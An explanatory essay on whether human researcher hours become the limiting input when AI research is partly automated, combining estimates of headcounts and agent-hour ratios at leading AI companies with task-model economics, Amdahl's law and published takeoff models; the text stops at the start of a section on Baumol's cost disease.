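# Human researchers as the limiting input when AI research is partly automated

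## What the claim says and the terms it needs

AI research is the work of making AI models more capable. It includes science, such as finding better training methods, and engineering, such as writing the software that trains a model across thousands of chips. The leading companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, each employ at most a few thousand researchers. Since 2025, these researchers have handed a growing part of their work to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to write code, run it and work through tasks with many steps with little help. A company can run as many copies of an agent as its computing power allows, but it has to hire people to get more researchers.

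This contrast leads to the claim that once AI does part of the research, the hours people spend on the remaining tasks determine how fast the research as a whole advances. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, raises the possibility that human labour will run short if agents help with some parts of research but not others. How much that matters depends on what the other parts are, and these are easiest to see in a single project.

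### One project, from question to decision

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from its training text if the hardest documents came last. Investigating this would involve the ordinary steps of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's account of how its researchers use agents, divides research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It takes this division from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

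Choosing the question takes human hours and almost no computing power. Someone has to judge that document order is a better use of the machines than dozens of other ideas. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text that the company's agents produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division, in which people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the skill of choosing problems, picking experiments and judging which results to trust.

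The researcher then designs an experiment, which might mean training two small models that differ only in the order of their training documents and comparing their scores on a fixed set of tests. Agents can now do much of this. In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Agents can evidently take over design when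 someone has already decided what counts as success.

Agents also write the code. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. Coding still takes some human time because agents need steering. OpenAI found that when agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the cases.

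Running the experiment uses computing power. The two models train for hours or days while agents watch for crashes and fix them. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

Suppose the reordered model then scores a little better on most tests and worse on mathematics. An agent can tabulate the scores in minutes, but deciding whether the gain is real, whether it would survive in a much larger model and what to try next takes judgement. Anthropic tested its models on decisions of this kind, using 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed the models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the best April 2026 model's proposal to the researcher's choice 64% of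 the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher chose badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

If the idea still looks promising, the last decision is whether to include it in a large training run, which commits a great deal of computing power at once. At OpenAI, humans make that decision. Pistillo and colleagues find that companies have delegated decision-making to AI less than any other part of research.

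In partial automation, AI does some research tasks with little human time, and people must still do the others, the unautomated tasks. Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own research is automated. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. To lead means to complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve the work. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any part of the research that Anthropic measured.

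Researchers predicted the order in which research tasks would be automated better than the speed. In 2024 the participants in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* unanimously expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Automation did start with coding, but agents were designing experiments within about two years.

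### Four premises and a ceiling

Spelled out, the claim rests on four premises:

1. Some research tasks still need people.
2. Research cannot skip those tasks or make up for them with more of the automated ones.
3. The number of people who can do them grows slowly.
4. Automated work is plentiful by comparison.

If all four hold, human hours are the limiting input, meaning the input whose increase would speed research most, because the other inputs are plentiful by comparison. Another fifty good researchers would then help more than another thousand agents, which could write code for experiments but not choose which ones to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies the same reasoning to people and machines: researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and without researchers there are no experiments worth running on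 it.

Amdahl's law, from Gene Amdahl's 1967 paper on machines with many processors, limits the overall speedup. If a fifth of the work is not sped up, the whole can become at most five times faster, however fast the rest becomes. If the document-order project used to take ten weeks, two of them spent on choosing, interpreting and deciding, it would still take two weeks even if agents cut the other eight to nothing. Anthropic reports seeing this effect internally, where a large increase in new code made human code review a bottleneck.

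The project above bears out the first premise, at least for late 2026. Most of the argument is over the second, which is less secure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a formal model of AI research, assumes that tasks are complements, so that a surplus of one makes up only poorly for a shortage of another. There are reasons to doubt this for some kinds of research. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy advises researchers to take themselves out of the loop wherever an objective measure of success exists. A company could do this with document order by having agents try a thousand orderings and keeping whichever scores best, without relying on anyone's taste. Anthropic similarly argues that most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

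Brute search needs a score that people trust, and Karpathy doubts the gains will carry over smoothly to areas where results are harder to measure. It also uses computing power to save human judgement, and some economists think computing power is scarcer. The second premise therefore looks strong for open-ended questions but weak for tuning something measurable.

On the third premise, Cotra (2026) assumes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the human workforce is growing at about its old rate while AI speeds up each researcher's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* simplifies further by holding the number of researchers fixed.

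Company figures support the fourth. In mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday; before June its agents had run for less total time than its people worked. Pistillo and colleagues report that the ratio was 5.7 by November. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, reports that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. A Korean summary of that study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives 19 to 1 for the research organisation alone. All these ratios count running time. An agent hour may produce more than a human hour or nothing of use, so the ratios show that agent labour is abundant but don't measure how much research got done.

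One finding, from the independent AI evaluator METR, seems to count against the whole claim. METR examined Anthropic's research in October 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the second point, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Even if the finding is taken at face value, a doubling is compatible with the four premises. A limiting input sets the pace of research, but that pace can still be fast. If the ceiling were five times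 the earlier rate, for example, research could double its pace twice before reaching it. The finding does count against the idea that Anthropic had already reached its ceiling.

### Hours, attention and waiting

People who call humans the bottleneck may mean any of three shortages, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged.

The simplest kind of shortage is too few human hours in total. Suppose a lab has twenty promising ideas like the one about document order, but only enough experienced researchers to pursue four. The other sixteen have to wait. The lab could get to them sooner by hiring more researchers or by reassigning staff from work that agents now do.

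A shortage of attention, by contrast, comes from the tasks that agents *can* do. Someone who runs ten agents has to brief each of them, read what comes back and notice which one has gone wrong. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees have taken on "meta-work", the study's term for building tools to keep track of agents and monitoring their output. More agents make this shortage worse, and a new recruit who starts ten more agents does not relieve it. More reliable agents would relieve it because they need less watching.

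The remaining shortage is of speed, and a lab can face it even when it has spare staff and all of them are attentive. A serial step is one that cannot start until an earlier one has finished, so adding people does not shorten it. Research has many serial steps because the result of one experiment shapes the design of the next. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, calls this serial experimentation. If the researcher needs two days to make sense of the odd mathematics scores, the follow-up experiment cannot start for two days, and ten researchers would not make sense of them in a tenth of the time.

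Cotra relies on this difference when working out what a doubling of progress at Anthropic implies. By Cotra's rough estimate, researchers there must be getting about ten times as much done with AI as without it. Cotra compares each of them to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to a team of ten, because a team of ten does not do ten times the work of one person. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved this speed-up by hiring any number of people. If that is right, agents already relieve part of the shortage of speed by shortening the work between decisions.

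It is easy to mistake evidence of one shortage for evidence of another. Pistillo and colleagues quote a figure from Anthropic that sessions with Claude at the company spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. We can't tell from this figure whether the person has no hours left that day, has lost track of the session among a dozen others, or is thinking. It also doesn't establish that the waiting does harm. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the workforce study does not cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent generates no text and costs little. The 80% figure is good evidence that agents are plentiful, but weaker evidence that research is losing time.

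### Why the claim lapses under full automation

Full automation means that AI can do every AI research task at least as well as the human staff. The first premise is then false, so the argument fails. Anthropic makes the same distinction. In one future it describes, people still set directions and judge results, and the parts of the process that have not sped up limit the pace. In another, AI systems build their own successors, and progress depends entirely on computing power and on how fast the systems find better ways to use it.

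The ceiling rises as the human share of the work shrinks, and it disappears when that share reaches zero. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the share of tasks that only humans can do falls by a set percentage with every 1% improvement in technology, so research progress loosens the limit set by human researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent runaway acceleration if automation advances quickly enough.

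Some experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe held a different view, called the "expanding pie". Each round of automation uncovers new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so people remain central even if research moves very fast. On this view, research stays only partly automated, and the claim stays true, as long as such work keeps appearing. Participants had trouble naming evidence that would settle the matter in advance, since each side could explain away what the other took as proof.

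Full automation in this sense concerns what AI can do, and companies may not permit all of it. Pistillo and colleagues count the handover of research as complete only when agents have both the capability and the authority to act. A company whose agents could do everything might still require a person to approve each large training run. Work would then wait for that person, as it does now, but the company could end the wait by changing a rule, without hiring or training anybody.

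## How many people do AI research at the leading companies

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). American companies submit this filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic was still revising its filing in November, when it submitted *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors can sue over false statements in these filings, so the figure is more reliable than most counts in the press, although the regulator does not vouch for its accuracy.

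Some press counts are lower because they are older. In October, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, gave Anthropic "more than 3,500 employees", a number taken from the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic had roughly 940 people at the end of 2024. If it then grew by a steady percentage each month, it passed 3,500 around the end of April 2026, so the count was nearly half a year out of date when it appeared.

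OpenAI's headcount is less certain. In March 2026 the Financial Times put it at about 4,500, citing two unnamed people, and reported a plan to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year (Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*). Palazzolo's organisation chart, *OpenAI*, last updated in mid-July, also gives roughly 4,500. Either the company had barely grown in four months or the chart used an old number. By December the headcount could be anywhere between 4,500 and 8,000.

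The best available number for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is an outside estimate. *How many employees work at DeepMind?*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts it at about 4,013 people in March 2026. The four-digit figure is not necessarily exact.

Meta's AI group and xAI belong to much larger businesses, so a company-wide headcount would mostly include people who do other work. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, is a private company with no comparable filing. An estimate of the number of researchers therefore has to start from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

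### From employees to researchers

Anthropic says the engineering side of AI research includes setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. People who do this work, such as engineers who keep training runs from crashing, therefore count as researchers here, whichever department they work in. Salespeople, lawyers, recruiters and engineers who build products for customers do not.

The headcounts above are not split this way. The three measurements that Anthropic has proposed for informing the public about AI development do not include the number of researchers. They cover how much research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

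Anthropic's study of its own workforce gives some hints about the mix of staff. Hochstein reports that the share of non-engineers is falling and that there are now seventeen engineers for each product manager, while Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing about the same study, mentions an emphasis on hiring for non-technical roles. Even a firm count of engineers would not show how many build models and how many build products.

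The study's two August ratios of agent hours to employee hours, 6 to 1 for the whole company and 19 to 1 for the research organisation, together limit how large that organisation can be. The company-wide figure is an average of the research organisation and everyone else, weighted by their hours. If *r* is the research organisation's share of staff and *x* is the ratio among everyone else, then:

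19*r* + *x*(1 − *r*) = 6

*r* would be largest if nobody outside research used agents, so that *x* is zero. Research staff would then account for all the agent hours, and *r* would be 6/19, or about 32%. With 5,300 employees, the research organisation would have at most about 1,700 people.

The real number must be lower, because people outside research do use agents. Hochstein reports the study's estimate of how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. Non-technical staff evidently run few agents by comparison, but product engineers probably run many. If staff outside the research organisation average two agent hours per working hour, the organisation has 24% of the staff, or about 1,250 people. If they average four, it has 13%, or about 700.

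This calculation is rough because it combines an August ratio with a September headcount, and both ratios are rounded. It also assumes that the study counted hours the same way for the research organisation and the company. The research organisation excludes some engineers who build the systems on which models train. Allowing for them, a reasonable range for Anthropic is 1,000 to 2,000 people, or 19% to 38% of its staff.

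OpenAI also sells to consumers and businesses, so the same shares are a reasonable first guess for it. DeepMind probably has a higher share, because its parent company handles much of the selling and administration. However, some of its scientists work on subjects such as biology, which does not count as AI research unless it makes models more capable. The 40% to 70% range used for DeepMind below is a judgement and is not based on a staff breakdown.

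| Company | All staff | Assumed share in AI research | People in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,300 (September 2026) | 19–38% | 1,000–2,000 |
| OpenAI | 4,500 (March to July 2026) | 19–38% | 850–1,700 |
| Google DeepMind | 4,000 (March 2026) | 40–70% | 1,600–2,800 |

The common estimate that a leading AI company has "a few thousand researchers" is reasonable as an upper limit. Anthropic probably has fewer, closer to one or two thousand. DeepMind could have a few thousand, and so would OpenAI if it has hired as planned, since 8,000 employees at the same shares would include 1,500 to 3,000 researchers. The three companies together have perhaps 3,500 to 6,500. Even if these estimates are off by half, the companies can run far more agents than they have researchers.

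Even fewer people can do the hardest remaining work. Fortune (2026) reports that relatively few researchers and engineers have the experience to train and improve frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The table counts a new hire who tests training data as a researcher, but that person would not decide what goes into the next large training run.

### From researchers to human hours

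A headcount has to become a number of hours before anyone can compare it with the work of agents. Take a company with 1,500 researchers, the middle of the range for Anthropic. A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks supplies 2,000 hours a year, so the company has:

1,500 researchers × 2,000 hours = 3 million human hours a year

Between 1,000 and 2,000 researchers would supply 2 to 4 million hours a year. If the same 1,500 people worked 60 hours a week, they would supply 4.5 million, though the last hours of a long week may well be worth less than the first.

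Researchers spend only part of this time on unautomated tasks. They also interview candidates, attend meetings and check on agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that technical employees at Anthropic who don't manage anyone spend 16% more time in meetings than a year earlier. People settle research questions in some of those meetings, so not all meeting time is lost to research. If half of all hours went to work that agents cannot do, the company would spend 1.5 million hours a year on it.

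Also, not every researcher can do every task. If only 150 of the 1,500 have the experience to plan a large training run, at most 300,000 of the company's 3 million researcher hours a year can go to that planning. A company can therefore be severely short of human hours for one kind of task while looking well staffed overall.

### Agent hours beside human hours

The same 1,500 researchers together work 60,000 hours a week. At the research organisation's ratio of 19 agent hours to 1 human hour, agents would add 1.14 million hours a week. That is about 760 hours per researcher, the equivalent of four or five agents running day and night. Over a year of 50 such weeks, agents would work 57 million hours and humans 3 million. At the company-wide ratio of 6 to 1, agents would work 18 million hours. The lower ratio may be more accurate for engineers who do AI research outside the research organisation.

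Both ratios depend on what the study counted. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, the study included only sessions that employees ran themselves. When an agent started other agents to handle parts of a job, the study added up the time of all of them. It counted time spent generating text and using software tools as work, but not waits of more than 30 minutes. It is unclear whether shorter waits counted. If they did, some of the agent hours are time an agent spent waiting for a person to reply.

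The study estimated weekly human hours by multiplying the number of employees by 40. Hochstein calls the 40-hour assumption naive. If Anthropic's researchers work 60 hours a week, the ratio of 19 falls to just under 13.

Other counting choices lower the ratio. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) separates sessions that employees direct from those in which agents run by themselves. Agent hours from both kinds of session combined passed human working hours at Anthropic in March 2026. The six-to-one ratio for August covers only directed sessions, so the total for all agents must have been higher. Counting rules may also explain part of the difference between Anthropic's 19 to 1 and the 3.1 to 1 that OpenAI's research organisation reported for the same month. Anthropic's researchers may use agents more heavily, but that probably doesn't explain all of a sixfold difference between two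 such similar companies.

### What an agent hour is worth

If an agent hour were worth a human hour, a ratio of 19 to 1 would give the research organisation twenty times the labour of its staff alone, or the equivalent of 30,000 researchers at Anthropic in our example. Nothing else known about the company suggests an increase of that size. Commits (saved batches of code changes) per engineer reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level, though Dominguez, who reports the number, trusts it less than any other in the study. METR's estimated doubling of progress is smaller still, but progress also depends on computing power and need not rise in proportion to labour.

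One reason for the gap is the kind of work the agents do. Dominguez describes fleets of agents that write missing tests, maintain infrastructure code and translate whole codebases into other programming languages. Much of this is useful, but a company would not have hired thousands of people to do it. In a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a reader argues that the fraction of work done by AI is a poor measure because companies do different work when they have AI. When labour becomes very cheap, people use it for tasks that were not worth doing before, and those tasks raise the count of agent hours as much as an important experiment does.

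The extra hours do not appear to be mostly waste. The workforce study compared agent-written code with code that the same employees wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found that employees deleted or reversed both at similar rates. The study also followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who did not, and found that output rose after adoption. The engineers chose when to start, so some of the rise may have other causes, such as a new project that needed more code.

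Anthropic's April 2026 trial on weak models supervising stronger ones allows a rough comparison of agent and human hours on a single problem. Two researchers worked for a week, or about 80 hours in total, and closed the performance gap by about 0.29 percentage points per hour. The agents worked for 800 hours and closed it by about 0.12 points per hour, so an agent hour achieved about 40% as much as a human hour.

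That rate probably undervalues the agents, because the last part of a gap tends to be harder to close than the first. But it may also overvalue them, because people had already defined the task. At 40%, the 57 million agent hours in the example would equal about 23 million human hours, still more than seven times what the researchers supply. The rate is zero for the decision to commit to a large training run, because companies reserve that decision for people.

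## How fixed human hours cap output when other tasks are automated

Agents at a company like Anthropic may already do several times as much work as its researchers, but only on tasks that agents can do. How much this speeds up research depends on how much the other tasks limit it. Economists study this with task models, in which a project is a list of tasks and a formula combines the effort on each task into output.

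### From effort to output

Take a research group that splits its hours evenly between five tasks: choosing questions, designing experiments, writing code, running the experiments and interpreting the results. Let xᵢ be the effort that goes into task i, measured so that each task starts at 1. Research output is then

Y = (average of xᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Y also starts at 1, so a later Y of 4 means four times as much research in the same time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a similar reading of a fourfold figure in Anthropic's documentation for its model Mythos Preview. On that reading, the model would help the company as much as if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour.

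The number ρ (rho) determines how much extra effort on one task can make up for a shortage on another. Suppose there are two tasks, with efforts of 1 and 3. If ρ is 1, output is the ordinary average, 2. If ρ is −1, output is the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals), 1.5. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the extra effort on the second task adds less and less, and output approaches the smaller effort, 1.

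Economists usually describe the same property with the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), which measures how strongly the best mix of tasks responds to their relative costs. Any negative ρ gives an elasticity below 1. A ρ of −1, for example, gives an elasticity of 0.5, so if work on one task becomes 1% cheaper compared with another, a group that wants the most research for its money raises the ratio of the first task to the second by about 0.5%.

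### Automating four tasks in five

Now let agents take over a share f of the tasks and put unlimited effort into them, while total human hours stay fixed. When ρ is negative, xᵢ^ρ shrinks towards zero as xᵢ grows. With ρ = −1, for example, an effort of 1,000 adds only 1/1,000 to the sum. The automated tasks therefore drop out of the average, and only the remaining share, 1−f, counts. If each remaining task gets human effort h, then

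Y = ((1−f) × h^ρ)^(1/ρ) = (1−f)^(1/ρ) × h

If people stay on their original tasks, h is still 1 and the gain is (1−f)^(1/ρ). The people whose tasks the agents took over add nothing. If the group spreads everyone evenly over the remaining tasks, h rises to 1/(1−f) and the gain is (1−f)^(1/ρ − 1).

Suppose agents take over everything except interpreting results, so that f = 0.8.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Gain if people stay put | Gain if people move |
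|---|---|---|---|
| minus infinity (no substitution) | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| −5 | 0.17 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| −0.65 | 0.61 | 12 | 59 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 25 | 125 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 3,125 | 15,625 |

If agents' work cannot substitute for human interpretation and no staff are redeployed to interpret results, even unlimited agents do not raise output, because every project needs as much interpretation as before and the same few people do it. Once the other four-fifths of the staff join them, the group can interpret five times as many results and output rises fivefold, which is the cap from Amdahl's law.

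With ρ = −1, more work on the other tasks partly makes up for limited interpretation time, so each hour of interpretation supports five times as much research. If people move to interpretation, the group also has five times as many of those hours, and its research output rises to 25 times the original level.

If one person spends an hour on each of the five tasks in turn and four become instant, a project takes one hour instead of five. This is the case of no substitution and full redeployment, since the person now spends all day on the fifth task. Amdahl's law gives the same fivefold gain, but it does so by taking the harmonic mean of the five speeds, which looks like ρ = −1 (Jones 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*). Anyone who takes ρ = −1 from Amdahl's law and then adds redeployment counts the freed time twice and gets 25.

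The results vary so widely because redeployment and substitution amplify each other's effects. With full redeployment, the gain is 1/(1−f) raised to a power that depends on substitution. The power is 1 with no substitution, 2 at ρ = −1, 3 at ρ = −0.5 and 6 at ρ = −0.2, so modest disagreements about ρ lead to large disagreements about output. Evidence from AI companies does little to narrow them. For the related question of how well labour replaces computing power, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates an elasticity of either 2.58 or about −0.1, depending on how it sets up the comparison.

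In every row, output is proportional to human hours, so doubling the staff doubles the gain. Automating more tasks can have a larger effect. Going from 80% to 90% raises the gain with redeployment from 5 to 10 if there is no substitution, and from 25 to 100 if ρ is −1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates progress in how much AI gets done on an automated task with a given amount of computing power from progress in what share of tasks it can do. Once agent work is unlimited, only the second kind of progress raises the cap.

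### How much agent work counts as unlimited

No company has unlimited agents. Anthropic's research organisation reportedly uses 19 agent hours for every human hour. If an agent hour achieves 40% as much as a human hour, which is a rough estimate, agents supply the equivalent of 7.6 human hours for each hour a person works. Spread over the automated four-fifths of the tasks, this gives each one 9.5 times its original effort. Interpretation, the remaining fifth, gets 5 times its original effort if everyone moves to it.

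With ρ = −1, output is then about 8 times the starting level, far below the cap of 25. Doubling the agents would raise it to about 12, while doubling the people would raise it only to 9.6, so human hours are not yet the limiting input in this example. They would become the limiting input once agents supplied more than 16 human-equivalent hours per human hour, and output would reach 90% of the cap at 144 such hours per human hour.

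With no substitution, four human-equivalent hours of agent work per human hour are enough to match the human work, so 7.6 is more than the group can use. Easier substitution therefore raises the cap, but more agent work is needed to reach it. The amount needed also depends on f. If agents could do only half the tasks, human hours would be the limiting input at ρ = −1 as soon as agents supplied more than one human-equivalent hour per human hour.

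### What published models assume about people

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it would take to go from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical guide to this work, Davidson's model uses three production functions of the kind above, one each for goods and services, computer hardware research and AI software research.

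According to Davidson, automating a fraction f of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−f). This minimum applies if AI only matches the effort that people now put into each remaining task. The maximum applies if AI effort is unlimited, and at the best guess of ρ = −0.5, it is the minimum cubed. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating 80% multiplies it by 5 to 125.

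In Davidson's model, human labour in software research grows rather than staying fixed. It grows by about 20% a year at first, then by 25% once companies and investors "wake up" to AI's potential, a rate that doubles it roughly every three years. This growth multiplies the gain from automation. People in the model also move to the remaining tasks without delay. Davidson acknowledges that this is unrealistic, but thinks it matters less if AI takes over parts of jobs and workers carry on with the rest.

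Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) applies the structure to the whole world economy, with a labour force of 3.6 billion that grows by 0.25% a year. Users can choose either of the two cases derived above. By default, workers move freely to tasks that AI cannot do, which Epoch AI considers a relatively aggressive assumption. In the alternative, which it considers extremely conservative, each worker is permanently tied to one task. In one of Epoch AI's examples, labour is unlimited on a third of tasks, with ρ = −0.5, and output rises by a factor of 2.25, which matches the formula without redeployment. If workers moved, output would rise by a factor of 3.4.

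GATE's default ρ of −0.65 is based on whole-economy estimates of the elasticity of substitution, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. It is weak evidence about AI research, especially because AI cannot automate research in GATE, where money buys research progress directly. Users can set ρ anywhere from −5 to −0.2. In the example with 80% automation, the gain is about 7-fold at −5 and more than 15,000-fold at −0.2.

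Jones models research itself, using a laboratory that has a fixed budget and buys human labour at a given wage and machines at a given price. The laboratory can therefore hire more people when that is the best use of its money. In the main example, ρ is −1 and a third of spending initially goes to machines. If machines became infinitely productive and also did 90% of the tasks that people now do, progress could speed up by a factor of up to 225. If they did only 25% of those tasks, the limit would be a factor of 4.

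Part of each gain comes from hiring. As machine work becomes almost free, the laboratory spends the third of its budget that paid for it on wages instead, and employs 50% more people. A company that could not find those people would get two-thirds of the gain (150 instead of 225, or 2.7 instead of 4). Jones's broader conclusion does not depend on hiring. With ρ = −1, even infinitely productive machines cannot speed progress up tenfold until they take over about half of the human tasks.

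In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) applied a smaller version of the model, with only coding and other work, to an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. The researchers' hours are fixed, but each of them can shift time between the two tasks. METR found that different assumptions fit the same rise:

- If the tasks substitute poorly, with an elasticity below roughly 0.5, AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster. Researchers then spend the time they save on other work, and their output rises 2.75 times.
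- If the tasks substitute almost perfectly, with an elasticity of 3, a smaller speed-up is enough, because researchers switch to coding nearly all day.

Researchers spend less time coding in one of these cases and more in the other, so records of how they spend their time could distinguish the two, while a count of code alone can't.

### Unequal, new and half-automated tasks

The derivation gave every task the same weight, which is unrealistic but easy to correct. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) gives a general formula with a separate weight for each task. If a group divided its hours sensibly before automation, the last hour spent on each task added the same amount of research. Each task's contribution to the average is then proportional to its hours, so both gain formulas still hold if f means the share of human *hours* that agents take over.

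The number of tasks automated is a poor guide to the cap, because the remaining tasks may have taken up much of researchers' time before automation. Suppose agents take over eight out of ten tasks, but the other two used to fill half the working week. Then f is 0.5 instead of 0.8. With redeployment, the gain falls from 5 to 2 if there is no substitution, and from 25 to 4 if ρ is −1.

Assuming a fixed list of tasks is harder to defend. In *The Race Between Machine and Man*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) model an economy in which new versions of tasks keep appearing, and people are better at these than machines. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's example of particle physics, where computers transformed important parts of the field, yet people still do a large share of the research tasks. In the five-task group, agents might create a new task, checking their output. If checking took as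 much time per project as interpretation, the staff would have to split their time between the two, and the gain with no substitution would be 2.5 instead of 5.

AI also rarely replaces all or none of the labour in a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) treats the share replaced as dependent on how complex the task is and how accurate the result must be. The last of the labour can be hard to replace. In a task that involved sorting items into 500 categories, 1% more training steps raised the share of labour replaced by 0.54% at small scale, but by only 0.11% at medium scale.

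Human work that remains inside automated tasks lowers the cap. Suppose a project used to take five human hours, one for each of five tasks, and the four automated tasks still need a quarter of their old human time. The project now takes two human hours, so the gain with no substitution is a factor of 2.5. If agents took over the fifth task, interpretation, to the same extent, the gain would be only a factor of 4. Such remaining work is probably common, since people at OpenAI often step in during longer agent tasks, although stepping in may take only a minute.

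In *Automation, Partial and Full*, the economist Jakub Growiec describes how automating some steps of a complex task increases the need for human work on the remaining steps, while automating the last step reduces it. A shortage of human hours can therefore hold research back at a task that is 95% automated, but not at one that is fully automated.

### Can plentiful work stand in for scarce work?

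Some people reply that research tasks don't have to be done in fixed proportions. A researcher who saw an odd score on a mathematics test might once have spent a day working out whether it was noise. Agents could instead repeat the run twenty times, which would answer the question with very little human thought. Some human work may also have been worth doing only when experiments were slow to build. A group that discussed every experiment for an hour when each took a week to build may not need to when agents build fifty a day.

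In the task model, automated work can replace some human work whenever ρ is above minus infinity. At ρ = −1 and 80% automation, a given amount of research needs a fifth as much human interpretation as before. Such substitution is more plausible for telling signal from noise than for open-ended questions.

Substitution can also happen when no single project is flexible. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), every firm combines its inputs in fixed proportions, but the economy as a whole behaves as if it could substitute between them, with an elasticity below 1. Similarly, managers at an AI company where judgement is scarce could favour projects that need little of it, such as tuning a measurable part of the training process. The company would get more research done, but not necessarily the research it would have chosen with more people.

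Jones proposes testing how far substitution goes by finding an important research task that became far less laborious in the past and checking whether the field then progressed much faster. In economics, a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, but understanding of economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Jones infers that ρ is well below zero. An earlier study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, covering hundreds of scientific and technical fields, also found negative values throughout, with a median of about −1. However, that study measured differences between the people on research teams, and machines may combine with people differently.

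The formula also assumes that ρ stays the same however lopsided the mix of work becomes. This is doubtful, because twenty repeats of a run may replace a day of thought, but another thousand would replace almost nothing more. Epoch AI accepts that a constant ρ is a simplification and expects the real relationship to change over time. Substitution is therefore more plausible for the first few doublings of agent work than for the 25-fold or 125-fold gains that the formula gives when agent work is unlimited. The cap would disappear only if ρ were zero or higher, and more agents would then keep raising output without limit even if the company never hired another person.

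## Baumol's cost disease: why researchers' time becomes scarcer and dearer

The task model shows how much research a fixed number of human hours can support, but not what those hours cost. When some activities become more productive and others don't, the others become more expensive, an effect economists call "cost disease". William Baumol and William Bowen made this argument in their 1966 study of the performing arts, according to Gray (2018), and *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) extended it to the whole economy.

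### Concerts and watches

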